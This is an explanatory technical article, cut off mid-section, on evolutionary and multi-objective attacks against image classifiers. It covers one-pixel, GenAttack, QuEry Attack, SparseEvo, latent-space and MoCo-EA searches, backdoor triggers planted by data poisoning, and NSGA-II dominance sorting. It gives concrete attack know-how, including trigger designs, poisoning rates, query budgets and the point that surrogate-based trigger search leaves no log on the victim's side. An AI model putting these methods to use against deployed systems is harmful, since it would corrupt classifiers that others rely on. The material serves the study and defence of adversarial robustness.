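# Evolutionary and multi-objective search for adversarial inputs and backdoor triggers

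## What is being searched for, and why search without gradients?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image as a list of numbers and outputs one score per class; the class with the highest score becomes the image's label. Small, deliberate changes to an image, or to the images used for training, can make that label wrong. An attacker who has the network's weights can find such changes by computing the gradient, which measures how much a slight increase in each entry of the image would raise or lower the network's error. In an evolutionary attack, the attacker doesn't use the gradient, but keeps a population of candidate attacks, alters them at random, tests them and retains the better ones. In the multi-objective version, each candidate gets several scores instead of one (for success and for invisibility, say), and the search ends with a range of compromises between them.

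### The altered input and the planted trigger

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered at test time so that a finished network misclassifies it. Write $x$ for the clean image, a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, $k$ for its correct label, and $M(x)_i$ for the score that the network $M$ gives to class $i$. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, count $x+\delta$ as an adversarial example if

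$$\|\delta\|_p \le R \quad\text{and}\quad \arg\max_i M(x+\delta)_i \neq k .$$

The left-hand condition keeps the change small enough that a person would still give the image its old label ($R$ is the allowed size, and the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ is one of several ways to measure it). The right-hand condition requires the network to misclassify the image, which makes this an untargeted attack. In a targeted attack, which is harder, the network must output one particular class $t$. The 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) gives the example of stop signs that vision systems have misread as speed-limit signs. A much smaller alteration can be enough. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) recoloured a single pixel.

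A backdoor attack starts earlier, before the network exists in its final form. The attacker plants a pattern, the trigger, in some of the training images, and whoever trains on those images builds the weakness into their own network. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, write the poisoning of one labelled image $(x, y)$ as

$$x' = x\cdot(1-m) + t\cdot m, \qquad y' = y_{\text{target}},$$

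where $t$ is now the trigger pattern and $m$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly it covers the original. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) supplies about the simplest instance possible: a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the bottom-right corner, with the label changed to class 0. Here $m$ is 1 inside the square and 0 everywhere else. The poisoned dataset is the clean data together with these doctored images, and the poisoning rate is their share, $r = M/N$ for $M$ doctored images among $N$. The experiments used rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, so in a set of 10,000 images the mildest version doctors 500.

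In a clean-label attack, the doctored images keep their correct labels, so a reviewer cannot find them by looking for mislabeled images, but NIST says that such attacks typically need more poisoned samples.

No network appears in the poisoning formula, and this matters for everything that follows. The trigger acts only through the victim's training, in which someone picks the network's weights $\theta$ to make the total error on clean and poisoned images as small as possible:

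$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \big[\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + L_{\text{poisoned}}(\theta)\,\big].$$

Each $L$ is the network's loss, a measure of its error, summed over the images of that kind. For the poisoned images, the attacker's label counts as correct.

An attacker can test a perturbation by running a network, but has to train one to test a trigger. A perturbation usually works for one image, while a single trigger should work on any image that carries it, provided the attacker can also get it onto images at test time. In NIST's taxonomy, backdoors are the only attacks that require control of both training and test data.

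### How large is the change, and did it work?

Attackers use three norms, and they can rank the same perturbations in different orders. The $l_0$ norm counts the changed entries. The $l_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of squares. The $l_\infty$ norm is the largest single change. Take a grey image of four pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, and three ways of altering it:

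| Change to the four pixels | $l_0$ | $l_2$ | $l_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.3, 0.3, −0.3, 0.3) | 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The top row is the smallest change under $l_0$ but the largest under $l_\infty$, so an attack that beats another under one norm may not beat it under a different one. An $l_0$ limit leads the search to change a few pixels conspicuously, while an $l_\infty$ limit leads to faint changes across the whole image. (In colour images each pixel has three entries, and Su and colleagues count pixels, not entries.) The attacker cares about how visible the change is, and all three norms are only proxies for that.

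The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs that get a wrong label or, in targeted and backdoor attacks, the attacker's chosen one. Rules for counting successes differ. Su and colleagues ran nine targeted attacks per image, one for each other class in a ten-class problem, and counted the untargeted attack as a success if any of the nine worked. This rule is generous because each image gets nine separate searches. For backdoor attacks, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* describes stamping the trigger only onto test images from outside the target class. With ten equally common classes, a trigger that does nothing would have an ASR of roughly 10% if the target class were included.

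A backdoored network must also perform normally on unaltered images, or the victim will discard it. Benign accuracy (also "clean accuracy") is the share of unaltered test images that the poisoned network labels correctly. It is usually compared with the accuracy of the same network trained on clean data. Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a visible patch in the style of BadNets, the first backdoor poisoning attack (2017), on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. The attack reached an ASR of 98.24%, while benign accuracy fell from 93.14% to 92.05%, so a victim who checked only overall accuracy would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

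### What the attacker can see, and what a test costs

The victim model is the network under attack. An attacker with white-box access knows its architecture and weights and can compute exact gradients. A black-box attacker does not have this access, but the term "black-box" covers several different situations.

Some services return only the score of every class, so the attacker can't compute the gradient directly but can still measure progress. A common measure is the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) counts an attack as successful once the margin drops below zero. A candidate that lowers the margin from 0.8 to 0.6 doesn't fool the model, but the attacker knows to keep it. Testing a candidate takes one query, meaning one input submitted to the victim model to read its output.

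Other services return only the label. A near miss then gives the same result as a hopeless attempt, so the search cannot use partial progress as a guide. Attackers get around this by starting from an image that the network already misclassifies and moving it toward the original without crossing back over the decision boundary. Each test still takes one query, but the attacker needs many more tests. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that powerful score-based attacks need dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands. I would not treat "dozens" as a general figure, because *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) had full access to scores and still needed a median of 11,081 queries to push photographs from the large ImageNet collection into a chosen class.

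The query budget is the most queries an attacker may spend before the attempt counts as a failure. An ASR means little without both this budget and the norm bound. Alzantot and colleagues allowed 100,000 queries per image on small-image datasets and 1,000,000 on ImageNet, and they computed median query counts over successful attacks only. This common practice can make a method that gives up on difficult images look more efficient than it is. The number of search rounds can't replace the query count, because one round may use several queries. Some queries may also count more heavily against the budget than others. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that earlier label-only attacks weighted all queries equally, and it treats the case in which queries that land in one particular class count for more. For example, a content filter might flag an account each time it blocks an upload.

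The most restricted attacker has access only to training data. Liu and colleagues assume a malicious data provider who publishes a poisoned dataset and has no control over how anyone trains on it. The attacker can't query the victim model because it doesn't exist yet, so they test triggers on a surrogate model, their own stand-in for the victim. For each candidate trigger, Liu and colleagues start from a surrogate trained on clean images, poison a sample of the data, fine-tune the surrogate for 20 epochs (passes through that data), record the loss, and restore the clean weights. With 10 initial triggers and 20 rounds of 10 new ones, the search requires 210 fine-tunings, or 4,200 epochs. Querying a model takes far less computation, but this search runs entirely on the attacker's own machine, so the victim has no log that could reveal it.

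Attackers can also use surrogates to make adversarial examples. They can train a substitute network, attack it with ordinary gradients and submit the result to the victim network, hoping that both make the same mistake. This saves queries, but success depends on how similar the two networks are.

### The evolutionary loop

An evolutionary search begins with a population of random candidates. The attacker evaluates each one on the objective, which is the quantity to be minimised, such as the margin. The attacker then creates new candidates by combining two old ones (crossover) or randomly altering one (mutation), and selects the better candidates for the next round. The rounds continue until an attack works or the budget runs out.

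The attacker doesn't need a derivative in this loop, because selection only compares candidates. If one has a margin of 0.6 and another has 0.7, the attacker keeps the first. The comparison still makes sense when the objective has jumps or flat regions, or depends on discrete choices such as which pixel to recolour.

That doesn't yet explain why anyone would prefer it, because an attacker with access to scores can also estimate the gradient. Javeri and colleagues give the usual estimator for a loss $f$:

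$$\widehat{\nabla} f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{f(x+\mu u_i)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u_i .$$

To estimate the gradient, the attacker shifts the image by a small amount $\mu$ in each of $m$ random directions $u_i$, measures the change in loss each time, and averages the directions, weighted by those changes. One estimate takes $m+1$ queries. An older attack called ZOO (2017) probes individual entries of the image, using two queries for each. Alzantot and colleagues calculate that a complete gradient for a 299 × 299 colour image would take 536,406 queries this way, for a single step. ZOO avoids this by sampling a few entries at a time, but it needs a great many steps. Later estimators greatly narrowed the gap with evolutionary search. In a 2018 comparison on ImageNet, GenAttack took a median of 11,081 queries and a gradient-estimating rival took 14,737 under the same $l_\infty$ bound, so query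 counts alone are a fairly modest reason to prefer evolution.

A better argument for searching without gradients is that some victims' outputs have no useful slope. If a victim rounds every pixel to a coarser brightness level before classifying it, a tiny nudge may vanish in the rounding, leaving the loss unchanged and the estimated gradient at zero. Against a defence of this sort on ImageNet, Alzantot and colleagues reported 95% success for their evolutionary attack and 8% for ZOO. Evolutionary search still relies on comparing scores, though, and Javeri and colleagues designed a defence that distorts them so that a helpful change can look harmful and the attacker discards it.

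Lack of access to gradients only partly explains why attackers search for backdoor triggers without them. The attacker can't get the victim model's gradients but owns the surrogate model and can differentiate it. Gradients are still awkward to use because an exact derivative of the final loss with respect to the trigger would have to pass through every weight update of the fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues' triggers also include a choice of which image frequencies to alter, which is discrete and so can't be adjusted in small steps. Evolutionary search treats the whole fine-tuning run as a black box, using only the trigger that goes in and the number that comes out.

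### Why the goals conflict

Any perturbation that fits within a tight bound also fits within a looser one, so the best available attack never gets weaker as the attacker permits larger changes, but larger changes are easier to notice. Liu and colleagues studied this trade-off for triggers on CIFAR-10 by minimising $\alpha$ times the classifier's loss plus $1-\alpha$ times the trigger's $l_2$ norm. As $\alpha$ rose, the attack failed less often and the trigger grew. Most of the change occurred abruptly between $\alpha = 0.425$ and $0.475$, and ten repeated runs at 0.45 gave widely scattered results, so an attacker could not reliably get the balance they wanted by setting $\alpha$. (This was one formulation with one gradient-based optimiser, and the optimiser may be partly responsible for the instability.) Fine detail is a good place to hide a pattern, but compression discards it. FTrojan,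 an earlier attack that hides its trigger in medium and fine detail, dropped from 99.82% ASR to 9.36% in the same 2024 experiments after JPEG compression at quality 90. Poisoning more images makes the model learn the trigger more firmly, but NIST notes that methods for cleaning training data also work better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of it.

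## How does a population of candidates find an adversarial input?

An attacker can avoid trading off success against visibility by fixing a maximum perturbation size in advance. The search then has a single objective, which is to make the model output a wrong label. These attacks differ in what a candidate encodes, how they compute its fitness (the number used to compare candidates during selection, which some attacks maximise and others minimise), and how they generate new candidates and replace old ones.

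### Five numbers for one pixel

The one-pixel attack of 2017 uses close to the smallest possible encoding. Su and colleagues represent a candidate as five numbers, which give the changed pixel's column, row and new red, green and blue values. Changing three pixels takes 15 numbers. The attack limits how many pixels change but not how much, so the new colour can be anything. In a targeted attack, fitness is the probability that the network gives to the target class, and the search tries to raise it.

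The search method is differential evolution, a general-purpose optimiser from 1997 that takes its step sizes from the population itself. To make a child for candidate $i$, the algorithm picks three other candidates at random and computes

$$v_i = x_{r1} + F\,(x_{r2} - x_{r3}), \qquad F = 0.5 .$$

Each child starts at one candidate and moves by half the difference between two others. These steps are large while the candidates are scattered across the image, and they shrink without a preset schedule as the candidates gather around a promising spot.

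(Su and colleagues print a plus sign inside the brackets, although they call this the usual formula. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Adversarial Sample Generation Based on Differential Evolution*, give the version with the minus. With a plus, the child's coordinates would be about twice as large as its parents', and many children would fall off the edge of the image.)

Here is one generation with a population of four instead of the 400 that Su and colleagues used. The picture is a 32 × 32 photograph of a dog, and the target class is "cat". The scores are invented, but the children are calculated from the formula.

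| Parent (column, row, R, G, B) | Score for "cat" | Child | Child's score | Survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (10, 12, 200, 40, 60) | 0.08 | B + ½(C − D) = (16, 24, 220, 145, 50) | 0.21 | child |
| B = (14, 20, 240, 100, 90) | 0.15 | D + ½(A − C) = (12, 7, 185, 20, 170) | 0.12 | B |
| C = (22, 18, 90, 180, 120) | 0.05 | A + ½(B − D) = (8, 17, 255, 45, 5) | 0.06 | child |
| D = (18, 10, 130, 90, 200) | 0.11 | C + ½(B − A) = (24, 22, 110, 210, 135) | 0.03 | D |

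The column of A's child is 14 + ½(22 − 18) = 16. Each child competes only with the parent in its own row. B's child scores 0.12, better than A, C or D, but the algorithm discards it because B has 0.15. C's child survives with 0.06 because C scored lower. Keeping the best four of all eight would have raised the average score faster, but it would also have removed both C and its child, and with them a little-explored region of the image. Su and colleagues credit the parent-against-child rule with keeping the population diverse. The generation used four queries, and the best score rose from 0.15 to 0.21.

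The real search ran for at most 100 generations. It began with random positions and with colours drawn from a bell curve around mid-grey, and on some of the images it stopped early once the target class passed 50%. It had no crossover. (Lin and colleagues do include it: their child takes each entry from $v_i$ with a fixed probability and otherwise keeps the parent's entry.)

The attack's success rate depended heavily on the test images. Su and colleagues reported untargeted success of 63.5% to 72.9% across three networks on a version of CIFAR-10 from the competition site Kaggle, but only 22.6% to 35.2% on the original CIFAR-10 test images. The Kaggle images contain unexplained rotations, blurring and stray bad pixels, and the Kaggle runs included pictures that the networks already misclassified, so the lower range is a better estimate of the attack's success against an ordinary classifier.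 On 150 ImageNet photographs, the attack fooled the older network AlexNet 16.0% of the time. It needed an average of 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations on the CIFAR-10 networks and 25,600 on AlexNet.

Some of this success did not depend on evolution. Recolouring random pixels fooled two of the networks on 49.7% and 41.7% of the Kaggle images, compared with 68.7% and 72.9% for differential evolution. The gap was widest on the third network, VGG16 (15.6% against 63.5%). Su and colleagues say in one sentence that random search had 100 tries per image and in another that it had 80,000 evaluations, so it's hard to tell how fair the comparison was.

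### GenAttack: noise over the whole image

GenAttack (2018) perturbs every pixel a little, within an $l_\infty$ limit, and always aims at a chosen class. A candidate is a full image of noise. For the ImageNet network that Alzantot and colleagues attacked, that means 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 numbers. The loop runs as follows:

1. Make $N$ copies of the clean image and add random noise within the limit to each.
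2. Query the victim with all of them. If the fittest already gets the target label, stop.
3. Copy the fittest candidate unchanged into the next generation, so that the search can't lose its best result.
4. Draw pairs of parents at random, with better odds for fitter candidates.
5. Build each child entry by entry, taking every value from one parent or the other.
6. Add fresh noise to a random selection of the child's entries, clip the result to the limit, and return to step 2.

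Fitness compares the target class $t$ with all the other classes together:

$$\text{fitness}(x) = \log f(x)_t - \log \sum_{j\neq t} f(x)_j .$$

Alzantot and colleagues say they chose this formula over the target score alone to push the other classes down as well. If the scores sum to 1, though, the second term depends only on the first, and the formula ranks candidates in the same order as the target score. But it changes the spacing between them, which affects step 4, where the odds of becoming a parent grow exponentially with fitness. Suppose the network gives the target class a score of 0.001 for one candidate and 0.002 for another. The two would have practically equal chances if fitness were the target score alone, but with the logarithms, the second is twice as likely to become a parent (at a neutral setting of the temperature, a parameter that sharpens or flattens the odds). At the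 start of a targeted attack on a network with 1,000 classes, nearly all the differences are of this size.

(There is a wrinkle in step 5. The child should inherit more from the fitter parent, but the printed formula divides one parent's raw fitness by the sum of both. Those values are negative until the target class holds half of the total score, and the ratio of two negative numbers favours the *weaker* parent. Presumably the formula should use the selection odds from step 4.)

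The attack used a population of six. A larger population needs fewer generations, but each member requires a query, and six was a reasonable compromise in a trial on 20 images. On 1,000 images per dataset with random target classes, the attack succeeded on 100% of MNIST's handwritten digits, with a median of 996 queries, and on 96.5% of CIFAR-10 images, with a median of 804. The $l_\infty$ limit was 0.30 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10, so the attack could change the digits much more.

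For ImageNet, Alzantot and colleagues added two techniques. The first evolves a small noise image and enlarges it to full size by interpolation, so that changing one evolved value shifts a whole patch of neighbouring pixels. The second shrinks the mutations when the search stalls, because large jumps find improvements quickly at first but later mostly destroy what the search has already found. The algorithm starts by altering each entry with probability 0.5 and by up to 0.4 of the limit. It multiplies both settings by 0.9 each time 100 generations pass without progress, down to floors of 0.1 and 0.15. On 100 photographs, the attack succeeded every time with or without the two techniques, but they cut the median number of queries from 97,493 to 11,081. Both were switched on together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

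### A penalty on the size of the change

A fixed limit gives the search no reason to stay well below it. One remedy is to add the size of the perturbation to the fitness. The genetic attack POBA-GA (2019) announces that aim in its full name, which begins "Perturbation optimized black-box adversarial attacks". A later method, QuEry Attack, makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022), in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, minimise

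$$\text{margin}(x+\delta) + \lambda\,\|\delta\|_2 , \qquad \lambda = 1 .$$

The margin comes from the network's raw outputs, and the second term is the $l_2$ norm of the perturbation $\delta$. Suppose $\lambda = 1$, and one candidate has a margin of 0.5 and a norm of 3.0, while another has a margin of 0.9 and a norm of 2.2. The totals are 3.5 and 3.1, so the second candidate wins although it is further from fooling the network. The attacker has to choose $\lambda$, which sets the relative weight of the two goals, before knowing which combinations of margin and norm are achievable.

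Lapid and colleagues introduced the penalty because most of their successful images lay at the edge of the permitted range, a result of their own initialisation and mutation operators. Each initial candidate is the clean image plus vertical stripes one pixel wide, with every stripe at plus or minus the limit in each colour. Mutation adds a square block of twice the limit, which the algorithm then clips. Almost every colour value that the search changes therefore ends up changed by the maximum amount. The penalty can favour a candidate that changes fewer pixels, but it has very little scope to make the changes fainter.

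The low query counts are largely due to the stripes. In untargeted attacks on 200 ImageNet photographs, with a limit of 6/255, QuEry Attack fooled the network Inception-v3 99.5% of the time with a median of 276 queries. With a limit of 24/255, the success rate was 100% and the median was one query, so for at least half the photographs the first random stripe pattern fooled the network and no evolution was needed. On CIFAR-10 with the 6/255 limit, the attack succeeded 91% of the time against the same type of network, with a median of 428 queries. GenAttack's figures are for targeted attacks, so they aren't directly comparable.

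### When the victim returns only a label

All of these fitness functions need scores, so an attacker who sees only labels needs a different one. A 2019 label-only attack on face recognition evolved lists of real numbers drawn from a normal distribution. This suits faint changes spread over the whole picture, but not a search for a few pixels, where each pixel is either changed or not.

SparseEvo was built for that task by Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2022), in *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models*. The attacker starts from a second image that already has the desired label, say a street sign, and wants to turn a photograph of a traffic light into a "street sign" while borrowing as few of its pixels as possible. A candidate is a mask with one bit per pixel. A 1 means "copy this pixel from the street sign" and a 0 means "keep the original".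 The search never has to look for colours, since the second image supplies them. (For an untargeted attack, the starting image is the original with enough salt-and-pepper noise to spoil its label.)

Fitness is the $l_2$ distance between the resulting image and the original if the label is one the attacker wants, and infinity otherwise. The goal is to change few pixels, but Vo and colleagues found the $l_2$ distance a workable substitute for the pixel count. In each round, the algorithm draws two random candidates and mixes them bit by bit into one mask. It keeps a 1 in this mask only where the best mask so far also has one. It then changes a small random share of the remaining 1s to 0 and queries the victim.

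With eight pixels, the best mask might be 11101101 and the mixed one 10111011. Their overlap is 10101001, and if mutation turns off the third bit, the new mask is 10001001. The attacker then tests whether borrowing three pixels is enough, where the best mask borrowed six. If the victim still outputs "street sign", the new mask replaces the worst one in the population.

Every new mask is a subset of the best one, so its distance to the original can't be larger. The attacker needs only one query, without any scores, to check whether the image still gets the adversarial label. But a pixel dropped from the best mask never comes back, so if two pixels work only in combination and the search drops one early, it can't recover the pair. The method is a randomised deletion process that uses the population to choose which pixels to delete next.

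In Vo and colleagues' example, the search got a traffic light classified as a street sign by changing 78 of 50,176 pixels. They tested 200 ImageNet photographs against the convolutional network ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 succeeded more often with 1,000 queries than the previous label-only method, Pointwise, did with 5,000. Targeted attacks needed far more queries. In a comparison on 100 photographs, 20,000 queries brought the accuracy of both networks to about zero if the attacker could change more than about 2% of the pixels. With only 10,000 queries, the transformer was much more vulnerable than ResNet-50.

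### Evolving the input of an image generator

The attacks described so far start from a given photograph. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (Nesmachnow and Toutouh, 2025) instead describes a search for new images that a classifier gets wrong. The images come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to turn a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. The space of such lists is called the latent space. The GANs in this study also accept a class, so the attacker can request a "3" or an airplane. Each candidate is a list of 100 numbers for digits or 80 for object images. The algorithm generates the picture, passes it to the classifier, and counts a success if the classifier's label differs from the requested class.

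They compared two fitness functions, both to be maximised. The first is 1 minus the highest class probability, and so rewards general uncertainty. The second, with $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two highest probabilities and $c_k$ for the probability of the requested class $k$, is

$$f_2 = 1 - |p_1 - p_2| + 1 - c_k .$$

Searching with $f_2$ found more errors, but $f_2$ rewards confusion at least as much as error. Suppose that for one generated 3, the classifier gives "9" a probability of 0.95 and "3" only 0.03. Then $f_2$ is 1.05. If it gives "3" 0.50 and "9" 0.49 for another generated 3, the label is correct but $f_2$ is 1.49, so selection would prefer the second picture.

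The success rates of up to 35% for MNIST digits and 75% for CIFAR-10 objects differ from attack success rates because they are shares of all the images generated during the search, including early failures. There were 523,273 errors among 1.5 million digits and 2,990,348 among roughly 4 million objects. There is no original image and no bound on the change. Some of the counted errors may be reasonable classifications, since a badly drawn airplane that looks like a bird may deserve the label "bird". Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that a person could correctly classify every generated image, but this presumably rests on samples, because five million images are too many to check one by one.

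With the same number of evaluations, a baseline local search that repeatedly mutated one solution, and restarted when it got stuck, found 410,017 errors among the digits and 2,193,465 among the objects, or about 27% and 55% by the same count. Evolution found 28% more errors on digits and 36% more on objects, but most of the yield came from searching a generator's latent space rather than from using evolution to do it. Difficulty also varied widely by class. The better fitness function produced 108,399 misread 3s but only 1,698 misread 9s.

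### Crossover along a curve

Crossover has a weakness that GenAttack shares with most genetic attacks. Half of one noise pattern mixed with half of another may not work as either, because a perturbation fools the network through many entries acting together. MoCo-EA, from May 2026, replaces this mixing. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo-EA*, join two parent perturbations $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ by a Bézier curve, a smooth path that a third point $\delta_c$ bends to one side:

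$$B(t) = (1-t)^2\,\delta_1 + 2(1-t)t\,\delta_c + t^2\,\delta_2 , \qquad 0 \le t \le 1 .$$

The control point $\delta_c$ starts halfway between the parents, which makes the path straight. The algorithm then measures the network's loss at $t$ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and moves $\delta_c$ in the direction that raises the loss. After five such steps, it picks the best point from each half of the curve as the two children. If the parents have +8 and −8 in some entry (in units of 1/255), element-wise crossover can only give the child one of those two values, while the curve can also give it any value in between. For example, if $\delta_c$ is 6 in that entry, the value at $t$ = 0.5 is 3.

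To move $\delta_c$ in the right direction, the algorithm needs the network's gradient. MoCo-EA is therefore a white-box attack, unlike everything else in this section. Kim and colleagues kept the rest of a plain evolutionary attack unchanged, with a population of 30, and compared the two on ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer for ImageNet:

| Data and norm | Success, plain | Success, MoCo-EA | Mean forward passes, plain | Mean forward passes, MoCo-EA |
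|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $l_\infty$ | 93.3% | 100% | 12,329 | 628 |
| CIFAR-10, $l_2$ | 6.7% | 100% | 28,052 | 513 |
| ImageNet, $l_\infty$ | 83.3% | 100% | 16,446 | 375 |
| ImageNet, $l_2$ | 13.3% | 100% | 26,103 | 375 |

A forward pass is one evaluation of the network, the white-box counterpart of a query. The gains are very large, but the success rates are all whole multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests a test on about 30 images. The count also leaves out the 225 gradient computations in each generation. Running time includes them, and for CIFAR-10 under $l_\infty$ it fell by a factor of 5, from 29.4 to 6.1 seconds per image, while the number of forward passes fell by a factor of 20. The plain attack uses fewer forward passes per generation (30 against 345) but needed hundreds of generations under this norm.

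It is less clear that the curve explains the gains. Kim and colleagues motivate it with a separate experiment in which they joined two successful perturbations of the same image and found that practically every point along the optimised path also fooled the network. They call this mode connectivity. On ImageNet, however, a straight line did as well for a single image under both norms in the table. The curve did better when one perturbation had to fool two different images. For pairs from the same class under $l_\infty$, 98.9% of points on the curve fooled the network on both images, against 35.0% on the line. But MoCo-EA attacks one image at a time. It also stops at the first success, so any two parents it joins have both failed. The new crossover is therefore a short gradient climb that starts midway between two failed perturbations. On ImageNet, one round of this climb plus a final check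 takes exactly 375 forward passes, and one round was always enough in both ImageNet rows. The plain baseline had no gradients, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the path from the benefit of white-box access.

### Why large images make the search expensive

Without gradients, a search needs far more evaluations as images get larger. A single changed pixel can be in any of 1,024 positions in a CIFAR-10 image, but in any of 51,529, about 50 times as many, in the 227 × 227 images that Su and colleagues fed to AlexNet. They used the same number of evaluations for both because they lacked time to run more.

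Random steps are inefficient when the noise covers the whole image. Suppose the victim's score falls fastest in one direction in the image's $d$-dimensional space. A random step of fixed length typically has only $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length along that direction, which is 1.8% for a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 entries, and 0.19% for the photographs in the GenAttack experiments. The rest of the step is perpendicular to that direction and uses up the permitted change without helping to lower the score. The attacker can compensate with a larger population or more generations, but either requires more queries.

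Better encodings shrink the space before the search begins, and each one puts some attacks out of reach:

| What a candidate encodes | Size of a candidate | What the search gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Position and colour (one-pixel attack) | 5 numbers per changed pixel | Changes spread over many pixels |
| Small noise image, enlarged (GenAttack) | Probably 27,648 numbers instead of 268,203 | Noise that varies from pixel to pixel |
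| Mask over a second image (SparseEvo) | 50,176 bits | Colours that the second image lacks |
| Input of a generator (latent-space search) | 80 or 100 numbers | Attacks on a particular photograph |

(The GenAttack entry assumes that the reported reduced dimension of 96 is the side of the small noise image.)

The one-pixel encoding is compact only when few pixels are changed. Vo and colleagues point out that the number of queries it needs grows rapidly with both the image size and the number of changed pixels. Encoding the 78 pixels of their street sign would take 390 numbers, and the search would have to find the right positions and colours at the same time.

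Lin and colleagues keep every entry of the image but limit each candidate to one sign per entry, +1 or −1. Differential evolution searches for the signs of the gradient. The attack then moves every entry by a small fixed amount in the direction of its sign and repeats. They report 100% success for untargeted attacks and over 95% for targeted ones, and they also fooled a commercial image-recognition service from Alibaba Cloud. The search doesn't have to find the exact pattern among the $2^d$ possible for an image with $d$ entries, because a pattern that agrees with the true signs somewhat more often than chance already lowers the score when all the entries move together.

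## What does it mean for one attack to dominate another?

An attacker who doesn't want to fix a coefficient like QuEry Attack's λ in advance can keep separate scores for success and visibility. Selection then requires a rule for comparing one pair of scores with another, and the usual rule is dominance.

### Six attacks with two scores each

Suppose the attacker records $m$ objectives, $f_1(x), \dots, f_m(x)$, for each candidate $x$ and wants all of them to be low. Candidate $x$ dominates candidate $y$ if

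$$f_i(x)\le f_i(y)\ \text{ for every } i \quad\text{and}\quad f_j(x)<f_j(y)\ \text{ for at least one } j .$$

If only the first condition holds, $x$ weakly dominates $y$, so two candidates with identical scores weakly dominate each other. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization*, apply this definition to attacks scored by the $l_2$ norm and by the probability that the network still gives to the correct class. Here are six invented attacks on one image, with that probability as the loss:

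| Attack | Loss | $l_2$ norm | Attacks that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1.20 | none |
| B | 0.25 | 0.70 | none |
| C | 0.30 | 0.90 | B |
| D | 0.60 | 0.35 | none |
| E | 0.65 | 0.80 | B, D |
| F | 0.95 | 0.05 | none |

B is better than C on both scores, so there is no reason to prefer C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A has the lower loss and B has the smaller change.

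A candidate is non-dominated relative to a particular set if nothing in that set dominates it. It is Pareto-optimal if nothing in the entire space of permitted candidates dominates it (Baia, Di Bari and Poggioni, 2021, *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach*). A, B, D and F are non-dominated among these six, but a seventh attack at (0.20, 0.60) would dominate B. The Pareto set contains all the Pareto-optimal candidates, and the Pareto front contains their objective values. The set can be far larger than the front. On OneMinMax, a standard test problem in which one objective counts the zeros in a string of bits and the other counts the ones, every string is Pareto-optimal. For 20-bit strings, the Pareto set has 1,048,576 solutions and the front has 21 points.

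An attack can be Pareto-optimal without fooling the network. The unaltered image has a perturbation norm of zero, so no perturbation can dominate it, even if the network classifies it correctly. In *Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization*, Suzuki, Takeshita and Ono (2020) include this image in the starting population and expect it to stay on the edge of the Pareto front throughout the search.

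Non-dominated sorting turns these comparisons into ranks. The first front is A, B, D and F. With those removed, nothing dominates C or E, so they form the second front. Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, avoid repeating the comparisons for every front. For each candidate, their procedure counts how many others dominate it and lists those it dominates. C starts with a count of 1 and E with 2. Removing B lowers C to 0 and E to 1, and removing D lowers E to 0, which puts both in the second front. For $N$ candidates and $m$ objectives, the number of comparisons grows with $mN^2$ in the worst case, compared with $mN^3$ for the older method, according to Deb and colleagues. With 100 candidates and two objectives, that is roughly 20,000 instead of 2 million. None of these comparisons requires the attacker to make a query.

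### Three places to fill

The algorithm in that 2002 paper is NSGA-II, the non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm II. In each generation, $N$ parents produce $N$ children, and the algorithm selects $N$ survivors from all $2N$. If the six attacks are three parents and their three children, there are three places to fill. NSGA-II fills them front by front until it reaches a front that doesn't fit. Here the first front already has four members, A, B, D and F, so one of them must be eliminated along with C and E.

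Dominance can't rank candidates on the same front, because it is only a partial order. *Mathematical Runtime Analysis for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (2021) describes how the algorithm extends it to a complete order by comparing ranks first and crowding distances second. The crowding distance measures how much empty space surrounds a candidate on its own front. For each objective, the algorithm sorts the front, takes the gap between the candidate's two neighbours and divides it by the range of that objective. It then adds up the results for all objectives. The candidates at either end of a sorted list get an infinite distance.

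On this front, the loss runs from 0.10 to 0.95, a range of 0.85, and the norm from 0.05 to 1.20, a range of 1.15. B lies between A and D, and D lies between B and F:

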